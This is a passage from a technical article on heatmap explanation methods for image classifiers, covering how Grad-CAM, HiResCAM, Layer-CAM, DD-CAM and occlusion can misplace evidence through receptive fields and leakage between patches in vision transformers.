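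With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve. After $n$ such layers, the receptive field extends $n$ pixels to each side, but the standard deviation of the influence is only $\sqrt{2n/3}$. For 10 layers, the reach is 10 pixels and the standard deviation is 2.6 pixels. For 40 layers, they are 40 and 5.2. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed more generally that influence within the receptive field tends towards a Gaussian, and that the pixels with a noticeable effect, called the effective receptive field, fill only a fraction of the theoretical one.

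Pixels at the far edge of the receptive field have little influence on a cell, but the cell still responds to an area much larger than the patch under it. The Gaussian that Kim and colleagues measured for VGG-16's last feature maps has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, while each cell's patch is only 16 pixels wide. About 20% of such a Gaussian falls within the patch along each axis, or 4% in two dimensions. On average, then, about 96% of a cell's sensitivity is to pixels outside the patch that the heatmap colours.

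That figure is the sensitivity averaged over many pictures. It doesn't show whether a cell's value in a particular photograph comes mostly from the patch beneath it or mostly from an animal's face three cells away.

### Pixels that can matter but stay blank

In the trained, masked VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM leaves 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% is a dead zone. The band above the dead zone, 37% of the image, can affect the score, but HiResCAM cannot highlight it in any picture.

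This blank band includes the middle of the picture, where ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject, so the network probably gets useful evidence from it. The fifth row of cells is the lowest that the head uses. If the receptive fields have the shape that Kim and colleagues measured, a pixel on the middle row of the image influences a cell in the fifth row a little under half as much as a pixel at that cell's centre does.

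HiResCAM gives the fifth-row cell the right amount of credit, but the display shows that credit higher in the image than the pixels that produced it. If a dog's face in the middle raises the score, the highlight appears above the face or on the top part of it. Someone who took the blank area for the dead zone would conclude that the network cannot use the face.

### Attention between image patches

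Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, move information much more freely. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted sum of information from all the tokens:

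$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the token for patch $i$, $v_j$ is information computed from token $j$, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes the weights afresh for each picture. Because none of them is exactly zero, every patch can affect every token after a single layer. (Some designs, such as Swin, restrict attention to small windows and shift the windows from layer to layer, so information takes a few layers to cross the image.)

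To see how this affects a heatmap, suppose a picture of a boat has just two patches, one of the hull and one of the water. The hull token starts with 10 units of evidence for "boat", the water token starts with none, and tokens pass on their evidence unchanged. The water token's attention weight is 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the hull, while the hull token's is 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the water.

| | Hull | Water | Water relative to hull |
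|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| After one layer | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| After two layers | 33 | 10.5 | 32% |

A head that averages the tokens includes the water's 10.5 units as evidence, so a correctly computed map shows the water about a third as bright as the hull. All of that evidence came from the hull, and the water's pixels contributed only indirectly, by helping to set the attention weights.

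If a transformer averages its tokens before a linear layer, each token's share of the score is as exact as a cell's share in a ResNet, as Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*. Mucsányi and colleagues still doubt that CAM works well for transformers, because it is unclear whether a token still describes its own patch after many attention layers.

### Background patches that store information about the whole image

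In large vision transformers, the tokens for some patches lose much of the patch's own content and store information about the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such tokens in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. These made up about 2% of its output tokens and had norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. They tended to lie in uniform background areas.

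To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on one token at a time. Given a large-norm token, a model identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. For types of car, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. But the large-norm tokens held less information about their own patches. A linear model recovered the patch's position from 22.8% of them, compared with 41.7% of ordinary tokens, and reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately.

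A patch of empty sky can therefore hold better evidence about the aircraft than a typical patch. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to reuse redundant patches as storage. The large norms appeared only in the three largest of DINOv2's six model sizes, and only after about a third of training.

To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Networks trained with registers no longer had the large norms, and their attention maps were smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large norms to a small set of neurons and moved those neurons' output to an extra token without retraining the network.

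*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, November 2026) investigates how global information enters the patches. Many transformers have a class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image for the final prediction, and other tokens can also take information from it. In 100 photographs, Ma and colleagues followed the background patches that later received unusually high attention from the class token. These patches first drew heavily on the class token, with an average attention weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply about two layers later, and the class token started to draw heavily on them only after that.

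The order of events suggests that direct transfer from the class token causes the abnormal norms. Ma and colleagues tested this by limiting how much attention any patch could give to the class token. Lower limits produced smaller norms. When patches could give the class token no attention, the average norm of the affected patches fell by 76%, from 523 to 124. Ordinary background patches had a norm of about 49 under the same condition, so direct transfer explains most, but not all, of the abnormality.

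They also prove, for a simplified transformer, that this transfer makes the patches more alike. If every patch gives the class token an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in each layer, then each layer reduces the largest relative difference between a patch token and the class token to at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ of its previous value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 36% of the difference remains after 20 layers. The proof leaves out most of a real transformer's components and assumes that the class token keeps pointing in the same direction, so it shows a tendency but doesn't establish how much mixing occurs in practice.

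These experiments tested features and attention maps, not class activation maps. But any map that adds up patch features depends on the same tokens, so a highlight on empty sky may come from this kind of storage. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) questions the assumption that a transformer builds its representation of the whole image from its final patch features. If the prediction draws on registers instead, part of the evidence has no location in the image, and a heatmap over the patches may look clean but omit it.

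### Covering the object

Karjauv's experiments are more closely related to class activation maps. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, applying the trained classifier to each cell separately gives that cell a score for every class. For a single class, the grid of scores equals the CAM before clipping, plus a constant.

Karjauv did this for five ImageNet classifiers, all with 7×7 grids, using validation photographs with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. A cell counted as background if it did not overlap any box. Karjauv first measured the share of photographs in which at least one background cell had the correct class as its top-scoring class, then repeated the measurement with everything inside the boxes covered.

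| Network | Type | Object visible | Object covered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% | 20.5 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% | 30.7 |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% | 53.4 |
| MaxViT | Convolution and attention | 90.3% | 37.9% | 52.4 |

The pixels outside the boxes are the same in both versions. If a background cell no longer predicts the class once the object is removed, its earlier prediction depended on pixels inside the box. The large drops for Swin and MaxViT therefore suggest leakage. In these networks, a class activation map for the correct class would often be bright over the background, and it would describe the cells accurately.

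In the remaining 36% and 38% of photographs, at least one background cell still gives the class when the object is no longer visible, which suggests that the models rely on context. For basketball, for example, the rate stayed at 96% for Swin and 98% for MaxViT. Karjauv noticed that the background predictions often fell on players and the court, so a highlight there may correctly show what the model used.

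However, covering an object also adds a flat shape with sharp edges, and receptive fields that cross those edges take in the new shape. A background cell can then give the class because of this shape rather than the real surroundings.

In a photograph of a garden spider on its web, Karjauv found that covering the spider itself caused ResNet-50 to label several nearby patches "garden spider". In the original, the model had labelled patches of web "spider web", so the change looks like reliance on context. But Karjauv then used an image generator to replace the spider with more web, and the model labelled the patches "spider web" again. When Karjauv put the same cover on this spider-free picture, some of them switched to "garden spider". Changing the cover's colour made no difference. This was a single photograph, and the reason for the switch is unknown.

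Similar increases may be fairly common in ResNet-50. For jacamars, a family of tropical birds, covering the bird raised the rate from 33.3% to 71.8%, and the rate rose by at least 17 points for 19 other classes. The overall fall of 5.8 points combines rises and falls, so it isn't good evidence that ResNet-50 has little leakage.

The cover could also make the fall overstate leakage. The network may not recognise real context next to a grey rectangle, so a cell there may stop giving the correct class. One of Karjauv's controls suggests that covers do not generally disrupt the cells they leave visible. Covering the background instead of the object hardly changed the share of object cells that gave the correct class, which went from 75.2% to 76.0% for Swin and from 33.7% to 33.5% for ResNet-50. Covers could still disrupt background cells more, since the evidence in those cells is probably weaker.

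Karjauv's other results don't fit the pattern the table seems to show, that transformers leak and convolutional networks mostly don't. In a small ResNet-18, covering the object lowered the rate by three quarters, from 60.8% to 14.9%, which is a proportionally larger fall than Swin's. Karjauv also trained linear classifiers on top of frozen networks using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With features from DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, the rate fell by about six points for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell more for the ResNet-50 (from 75.7% to 53.1%) than for the transformer (from 88.8% to 73.3%).

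Attention lets information leak between distant parts of an image in one step, but the amount of leakage evidently also depends on the training and the pictures. The measure counts a photograph if even one background cell gives the class, so it doesn't show how much of a heatmap's brightness lies in the wrong place.

### Isolating the parts of an object

Another way to detect leakage is to compare features computed from the whole picture with features computed from one part alone. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs of birds and faces in which each attribute belongs to a known part (bill shape, for example, belongs to the head).

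They divided each bird or face into parts and computed the features for every part in two ways. In what they call late masking, the transformer processed the whole image, and they then averaged the tokens within each part. In early masking, they blocked attention between the parts in every layer, so a part's features could depend only on its own pixels. For each version, they trained a linear model to predict all the attributes from one part's features.

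If features stay local, the head should predict the bill's shape much better than the wing does. Aniraj and colleagues define part specificity as the average precision of the predictions from the right parts minus that from the wrong parts, on a scale where 1 is perfect precision. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the results were:

| Photographs | Whole image processed together | Parts isolated |
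|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

With ordinary features, the wrong part was therefore almost as good as the right one for predicting an attribute. A small difference alone would not prove leakage, because attributes of different parts are often correlated. A bird's head and wings may have matching colours, so even an isolated wing can help predict the colour of the head. The isolated features show how much of the similarity comes from such correlations. For faces, where the correlations are weaker, isolation increased part specificity about sevenfold. Isolation also increased part specificity in all the other transformers for which Aniraj and colleagues could make the comparison, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

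They ran a related test on chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormalities. For each abnormality, they found the part of the image whose features predicted it most strongly and checked whether that part overlapped the outline at all. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, it did in 53% of cases with ordinary features and 62% with isolated ones, averaged over ten kinds of finding. The largest gain was for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), where the rate rose from 40% to 90%. All the pneumothorax rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten cases. For lung lesions, isolation lowered the rate from 43% to 36%.

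Aniraj and colleagues also trained a model with a second stage that processes each part in isolation. Its rate was 76%, compared with 58% for a one-stage model. This gain is harder to interpret because another two-stage version, with equally strict isolation but a different training rule, reached only 56%. The training rule behind the best result also produced larger parts, which are more likely to touch the outline by chance.

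These experiments test attention over features, an explanation method in which the model selects a part and then uses the features found there. They do not test CAM. Both approaches assume that features stored at a location describe that location, and the results show that this assumption can fail badly within a single object. A class activation map could highlight a bird's wing because the wing's tokens hold information about the bill.

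*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how much five classifiers that explain their answers through parts of the image depend on such leakage. When the classifiers processed each part separately, their accuracy on 200 bird species fell by 33 to 82 points, partly because they had never seen isolated parts before. After retraining on isolated parts, one classifier, PDiscoFormer, recovered from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%. The other four remained 9 to 67 points below their original accuracy.

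They also removed one part's pixels from the image and measured how much evidence the classifier still assigned to that part. Across the five classifiers and three ways of replacing the pixels (a uniform colour, blur and noise), between 62% and 108% of the evidence remained. The results with a uniform colour, which ranged from 66% to 86%, are easier to interpret because blur leaves some of the original content in place.

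A control experiment supports the explanation that attention caused this. Tomczyk and colleagues built two versions of their own classifier with the same parts. After they replaced a part with a uniform colour, 86% of the evidence remained in the version with ordinary attention between parts, compared with 6% in the version that isolated them. Like Aniraj and colleagues, they did not use class activation maps for their explanations, but any heatmap could be tested the same way, by erasing the pixels under a highlight and checking whether the highlight stays.

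### Pixels that could not matter and pixels that did little

Unused cells and leakage usually involve different errors. When a cell is unused, the map can highlight pixels that could not have affected the model's output, as in the dead zone of the masked VGG-16 and the disconnected images in Rao and colleagues' grids.

The case is rarely as clear when information leaks into a cell that the head does use. The pixels under that cell are almost always within its receptive field, so they can affect the score, though they may have had very little effect in a given image.

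A small change to the four-pixel example makes it more realistic. Suppose the middle weight of the filter is 0.1 instead of 0, so that each cell also takes in a little of the pixel beneath it:

$$A = (0.2,\; 0,\; 10.1,\; 0) \qquad\qquad y = 10.3$$

The map puts 98% of its brightness on pixel 3, which contributed 0.1 to the score, or about 1%. Pixel 1 contributed the other 10.2. But pixel 3 is now relevant in principle, because if its value were 100 instead of 1, it would contribute 10, nearly as much as pixel 1.

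In the original four-pixel example, the leaked highlight fell on a pixel with no influence on the output. In the masked VGG-16, however, pixels in the blank band can affect the output even though the head does not use the cells over them.

In most cases, though, the difference determines what evidence can expose the error. A transformer with full attention between patches usually has no dead zone, because every patch has some path to the score. To prove leakage, one must then show that the highlighted pixels had little effect on the score compared with pixels elsewhere. HiResCAM can therefore get a perfect score of zero on the dead-zone test and still highlight the wrong pixels in the rest of the image.

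### Feature leakage in input gradients

Taking the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels instead of the cells avoids contextual leakage in the four-pixel example, where the gradient is 5 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 3. In trained networks, however, these input gradients can have another fault, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli call feature leakage in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Despite the similar name, it is a different phenomenon from contextual leakage.

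Shah and colleagues made images from two stacked blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed their answers, but the input gradients highlighted both blocks.

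In networks trained on images in which the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted the digit but not the square pattern. The earlier highlight on the pattern had therefore depended on where the digit appeared in other training images. With contextual leakage, by contrast, the information comes from another part of the same image.

The result makes sense because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. A network that has to recognise digits in either block may respond to small changes in both, even when one contains no digit. The gradient at a location would then reflect both what is there and what could have appeared there.

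Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the informative feature appears in one block in the first half of the input, and the second half contains only noise. They show that an optimal classifier (one with the widest possible margin between the classes) exists whose gradient is equally large in every block where the feature could appear and zero in the rest. The gradient correctly excludes the second half, but it doesn't show which block held the feature in a given image.

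In networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their input, the gradients instead highlighted the digit and mostly left the square pattern dark, although Shah and colleagues could not fully explain why. In a standard network, using gradients to trace a bright cell back to the pixels could move the highlight from the wrong part of the picture to a place where the evidence appeared only in other pictures.

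## Alternatives to Grad-CAM and what they guarantee

HiResCAM weights each cell by its own gradient, which removes highlights on cells that the head doesn't use, but it doesn't address leakage. Addressing leakage requires methods that work on the pixels themselves or keep parts of the image separate inside the network.

### HiResCAM's two guarantees

The first guarantee holds for any head. If no change to a cell's values could alter the score, the gradient at that cell is zero in every channel. HiResCAM multiplies the cell's values by those zeros, so the cell stays dark, however many layers the head has. (Enlarging the map can still spread a neighbouring cell's brightness over it.)

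The second guarantee is stronger and requires a head with a single linear layer. With a weight $w^k_{ij}$ for each cell of each channel and a constant bias $b$, the score is

$$y = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$, so HiResCAM's value at a cell, before clipping, is $L_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$. Adding up the cells gives

$$\sum_{i,j} L_{ij} = y - b$$

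Each cell's value is also exactly the amount by which the score would fall if that cell were zero in every channel.

Draelos and Carin measured how far maps lay from "the locations the model used" in two networks of this kind, using the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC, which has 20 types of object. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every type, because the proof makes its map identical to the map of those locations. The experiment is therefore useful as a measure of Grad-CAM's distance, the average of which ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

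When the head has several layers, the values HiResCAM gives the cells may not add up to the score. Suppose two cells both hold 3, and the head adds them, subtracts 4 and applies a ReLU. The score is 2. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell 3, for a total of 6. Setting either cell to zero would lower the score by only 2.

For a head built from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the general relation is

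$$y = \beta + \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}$$

where $\beta$ combines the biases along the active paths. In the example, $\beta$ is −4. A single linear layer has the same constant for every picture, but here $\beta$ changes whenever a different set of units is active. Even if $\beta$ happens to be zero, removing a cell can switch units on or off, so the cell's value doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

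Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM has no proven guarantee to highlight only relevant locations in such networks. Their caution is justified for cells that could affect the score but did little in a particular picture. It is too pessimistic for cells with no influence at all, which the first guarantee still covers. That guarantee is why HiResCAM left the dead zone dark in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG-16, whose head has three fully connected layers. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

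### When the gradient is zero or noisy

A model may have used a cell that is dark in a HiResCAM map. Suppose a head computes the smaller of 1 and $A_1 + A_2$, which it can do with one ReLU, and both cells hold 1. The score is 1, and a small change to either cell doesn't affect it, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. But setting both cells to zero would lower the score to 0. The gradient misses this dependence because the head is saturated, meaning that the cells supply more evidence than a score of 1 requires.

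Gradients can also be noisy, especially at layers far from the output. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes noisy maps at intermediate layers to "shattered" gradients, which change erratically with small changes in the input. Grad-CAM reduces some of this noise by averaging gradients across cells. If the noise were independent from cell to cell, averaging over a 7×7 grid would reduce it by a factor of seven. HiResCAM loses this smoothing because it keeps the differences between cells. *Relevance-CAM* replaces the gradients with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, but it sums them into one weight per channel, so it can still highlight cells that the head doesn't use.

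### Layer-CAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to find objects more precisely by combining maps from coarse and fine layers. Their main applications are locating and outlining objects with a classifier that has learned only from image labels. Layer-CAM also multiplies each cell by its own gradient, but it first sets negative gradients to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

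A cell that cannot affect the score has zero gradient here too, so Layer-CAM has HiResCAM's first guarantee. It lacks the second because it discards evidence against the class before adding up the channels. Suppose two channels have values of 4 and 5 at one cell, and a linear head gives them weights of 1 and −2. The cell contributes 4 − 10 = −6 to the score. HiResCAM gives the cell −6, which is clipped to zero, so the cell appears dark. Layer-CAM drops the −10 and gives the cell 4, so it highlights a cell that lowered the score.

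Discarding the negative gradients also makes the map depend less on what the head has learned. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the head's weights with random ones and compared the maps of 60 brain scans before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.92 for Layer-CAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. Layer-CAM's maps probably changed so little because, with hundreds of channels, a sum that uses only the positive half of a random set of weights still roughly follows the total activity at each cell. Layer-CAM's brightest point was nevertheless inside the tumour in 30.7% of scans, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM. Layer-CAM can therefore be good at finding objects while showing little about how the head weights the channels.

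### Keeping only the strongest patterns

SVD-Fusion CAM, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is a compromise between using one weight per channel and using the full gradient. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix $G$ (one row per cell, one column per channel) into a sum of components, each of which combines one spatial pattern with one mix of channels. The method keeps the strongest $k$ components and uses their sum, $\hat{G}_k$, in place of the gradients in HiResCAM's formula. It reduces to HiResCAM if it keeps every component, and to Grad-CAM if it is forced to use a single, flat spatial pattern.

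The shortened matrix preserves HiResCAM's first guarantee. If the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest channel mixes, then

$$\hat{G}_k = G\,V_k V_k^{\top}$$

so each row of $\hat{G}_k$ depends only on the same row of $G$. A cell with zero gradient in every channel has a row of zeros, which stays zero. Grad-CAM's average mixes the rows instead, and that is how gradients from used cells reach unused ones. SVD-Fusion CAM can still give a channel a weight at a cell where the head ignores that channel, provided that the head uses other channels there.

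The values no longer add up to the score, even for a single linear layer, unless the discarded patterns contribute nothing. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that, among matrices with at most $k$ patterns, $\hat{G}_k$ has the smallest worst-case error in predicting how the score responds to small changes in the feature maps. HiResCAM has zero error by this measure. On real images, five patterns retained only 63–69% of the gradient's energy, and the method used fewer, three for brain scans and one for photographs.

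SVD-Fusion CAM is better at locating targets. On the brain scans, the brightest point of the two-layer version's map fell inside the tumour much more often than HiResCAM's (43.3% against 25.4%). On 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, where the objects are larger, the brightest point fell inside the object 94.7% of the time, against 91.4% for HiResCAM. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues restored pixels in order of their brightness on the map and tracked the class score, they found no reliable difference from HiResCAM. SVD-Fusion CAM took 944 milliseconds per scan, 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

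### The fewest channels that keep the prediction

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) try to reduce clutter by leaving out most channels. They look for a set of channels that is sufficient, meaning that the network still predicts the same class when every other channel is set to zero. They also want the set to be 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one of its channels changes the prediction. There may be several such sets, and the one they find need not be the smallest.

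DD-CAM's search comes from delta debugging, a technique for finding the part of an input that makes a program crash. The search sets half of the channels to zero, then the other half, and discards a group if the prediction stays the same without it. If it can't discard either half, it tries smaller groups, down to single channels. DD-CAM then weights each remaining channel by how much the class score falls without it and adds up the weighted feature maps.

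For heads with global average pooling and one linear layer, Khadka and colleagues test each channel only once, which doesn't always give a 1-minimal result, although they say it does. Suppose three channels contribute 1, 3 and −3.5 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total of 0.5. Removing either the first or the second would reverse the lead, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 4. The first channel is now unnecessary, but the search doesn't return to it.

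In convolutional networks, DD-CAM also applies a single weight to each whole channel. The four-cell example has only one channel, so that channel is the minimal set, and the DD-CAM map is the same as Grad-CAM's, with its peak on a cell that the head does not use. In vision transformers, the search selects patch tokens instead of channels, so each patch gets its own weight. The search selects these tokens just before the last block, after the earlier blocks have all mixed information between tokens.

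Khadka and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by the average drop in confidence when only the highlighted region remains visible.

| Networks | DD-CAM | Grad-CAM | Layer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 13.9% | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 16.1% | 19.1% | 29.9% |
| Two vision transformers | 8.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |

Grad-CAM's averaging alone can't explain the large gap for transformers, since Layer-CAM doesn't average and did worse. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.05 for Grad-CAM.

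On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's highlights also overlapped radiologists' boxes much better than Grad-CAM's (0.263 against 0.060, where 1 is a perfect match). The network was a DenseNet-121, which normally ends in global average pooling. Grad-CAM's weights are already exact at the layer that feeds the pooling, so if the maps came from that layer, the better overlap would not come from correcting the weights.

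### Covering pixels

Occlusion avoids the question of what a cell contains, because it measures the effect of covering pixels directly:

$$\Delta_P = y(x) - y(x \text{ with patch } P \text{ covered})$$

In the four-pixel network whose filter reads two places to the left, covering pixel 1 with zero lowers the score from 10 to 0, and covering pixel 3 does not change the score. Occlusion therefore correctly identifies pixel 1 as the one the model used, whereas CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all highlight pixel 3.

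If a patch lies entirely inside a dead zone, its value is exactly zero, no matter what covers it. A patch that straddles the border can have an effect, and the map then assigns that effect to the whole patch. With 32-pixel patches, a false highlight can extend up to 31 pixels into the dead zone.

A smaller patch would reduce this error but miss more evidence that appears twice. If either of an animal's eyes is enough for the classifier, covering one eye at a time doesn't change the output, so both eyes look irrelevant. A patch large enough to cover both can reveal their effect but can't show where in the patch the evidence is.

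The fill also matters, because the cover itself can affect the score, as Rao and colleagues warn. Tomczyk and colleagues removed everything except one part of a bird and measured how much the evidence for that part changed. For the classifier PDiscoFormer, it changed by 43% when they used a uniform colour or noise, but by only 21% when they used blur. An occlusion map therefore shows the effect of one particular replacement, and a different fill may give a different map.

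Occlusion is also slow. Moving a 32-pixel patch across a 224-pixel image in steps of 16 pixels takes 169 extra runs of the network.

### A trial in prostate cancer

In *Beyond Occlusion* (December 2025), Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues looked for a faster replacement for occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer. They cut slides of 87 biopsies from 10 patients into overlapping tiles of 512×512 pixels. The computation required for one slide with 1,499 tiles was as follows.

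| Method | Time for one slide | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1.0 minute | 1.1 GB |
| HiResCAM | 2.2 minutes | 1.6 GB |
| Occlusion | 26.9 minutes | 36.3 GB |

Krebs and colleagues use a VGG-16 with global max pooling and one linear layer. This pooling passes on only the largest value in each channel. If a channel holds 5 in one cell and 4.9 in another, and has a class weight of 2, it adds 10 to the score. CAM gives the cells 10 and 9.8, although the second contributed nothing. HiResCAM gives them 10 and 0, which correctly add up to the channel's contribution. But a cell's HiResCAM value no longer predicts the effect of removing that cell. Setting the first cell to zero would lower the score by only 0.2, because the second would take its place. Krebs and colleagues note that HiResCAM's guarantees don't directly apply to their network.

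To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the 10% to 50% of pixels that each method highlighted most, using a removal technique designed to reveal little about the shape of the removed area. The model's score fell more when CAM, HiResCAM or Grad-CAM++ chose the pixels than when occlusion did. HiResCAM did worse than the other two CAM methods when larger shares were removed, but its maps consistently agreed well with occlusion's.

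One pathologist then reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps without seeing the occlusion maps. Both showed the patterns that indicate cancer, and CAM also showed patterns of healthy tissue. The pathologist found that HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns, but with "much more false positive labels". A highlight on healthy tissue may be an error in the map, or it may correctly show a mistake by the model, and we can't tell which from this review.

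Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which reduced the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The speed gain is clear, but the evidence that HiResCAM is better than plain CAM is weaker. That evidence comes from one network and one pathologist, and the tests gave conflicting results.

### Isolating regions inside the network

Another way to prevent leakage is to build a classifier in which regions can't exchange information. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) uses one stage to select the patches that contain the object and a second to classify the object from those patches alone. The paper argues that the selection must be all-or-nothing because a soft mask lets some information through from every region. This design stops information from passing between the object and the background, but not between parts of the object.

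The two-stage transformer that Aniraj and colleagues introduced in May 2026 also keeps the parts separate. Its second stage gives each part its own class token and allows attention only within that part. Hard (all-or-nothing) masks normally stop the first stage from learning from the second stage's errors, so the best version uses hard masks to compute its answer but soft ones to compute the training gradients. In the chest X-ray test, this version had an overlap rate of 76%, compared with 28% when the masks were soft throughout. Running two stages roughly doubles the computation.

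The guarantee covers what the second stage computes from each part. The first stage still uses the whole image to outline the parts, so pixels on a bird's wing could affect the outline of its head, and the outline itself can carry information.

Tomczyk and colleagues took isolation further in November 2026 with a classifier that divides an object into six parts and computes the class score as an exact sum of terms for single parts and pairs of parts. Each term uses only the patches of its own part or pair. On photographs of birds, aircraft and cars, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points lower than that of the same model with full attention. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between a part's computed contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers they tested.

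These designs explain their own predictions and can't explain a network that is already trained. They also don't show which pixels within a part mattered.

### Which faults remain

For an existing network, the choice of method depends largely on the network's head. The table lists leakage and two other faults. "Unused cells" means that the map can highlight cells that the head uses little or not at all. "Amounts" means that the cell values need not add up to the score, even before clipping and ignoring any fixed bias. The convolutional columns assume that the map comes from the layer that feeds the head, and the transformer column assumes that it comes from just before the last block. All the methods except occlusion are also limited by the size of the grid cells.

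| Method | Convolutional, global average pooling, one linear layer | Convolutional, a weight per cell, one linear layer | Convolutional, a weight per cell, several layers | Transformer with a class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Leakage | Leakage, unused cells, amounts | Leakage, unused cells, amounts | Leakage, unused cells, amounts |
| HiResCAM | Leakage | Leakage | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, amounts |
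| Layer-CAM | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, amounts |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | Leakage | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, amounts | Not tested |
| DD-CAM | Leakage, amounts | Leakage, unused cells, amounts | Leakage, unused cells, amounts | Leakage, amounts |
| Occlusion | Amounts; depends on patch and fill | Amounts; depends on patch and fill | Amounts; depends on patch and fill | Amounts; depends on patch and fill |

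## Why common checks miss the error

Researchers usually test whether a heatmap is trustworthy by randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes, measuring the map's overlap with the object, or removing the highlighted pixels and seeing how the model's score changes. A map can do well on all three tests even if it highlights parts of the image the model did not use.

### Randomising the network

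*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. The first compares a trained network's map with the maps it produces as its weights are replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. The second compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

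Some popular methods failed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and drops negative ones on the way, produced nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Grad-CAM passed, but not on every measure. By structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are, its maps for the network Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the failed methods' maps did.

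Passing the test means that the map depends on the weights, but it can still be wrong about location. Suppose that a network has two channels and two cells, and that its head can use only the upper cell. The first channel holds 1 in the upper cell and 4 in the lower one, and the second holds 3 and 1. The trained weights for the upper cell are 2 and 1, and randomising changes them to −1 and 2. The weights for the lower cell stay at zero. After clipping and rescaling, the maps are:

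| Method | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 upper, 1 lower | 1 upper, 0 lower |
| HiResCAM | 1 upper, 0 lower | 1 upper, 0 lower |

Grad-CAM passes the check because its map changes completely, even though its original map was brightest over the cell the model did not use. HiResCAM fails the check, although both of its maps are correct.

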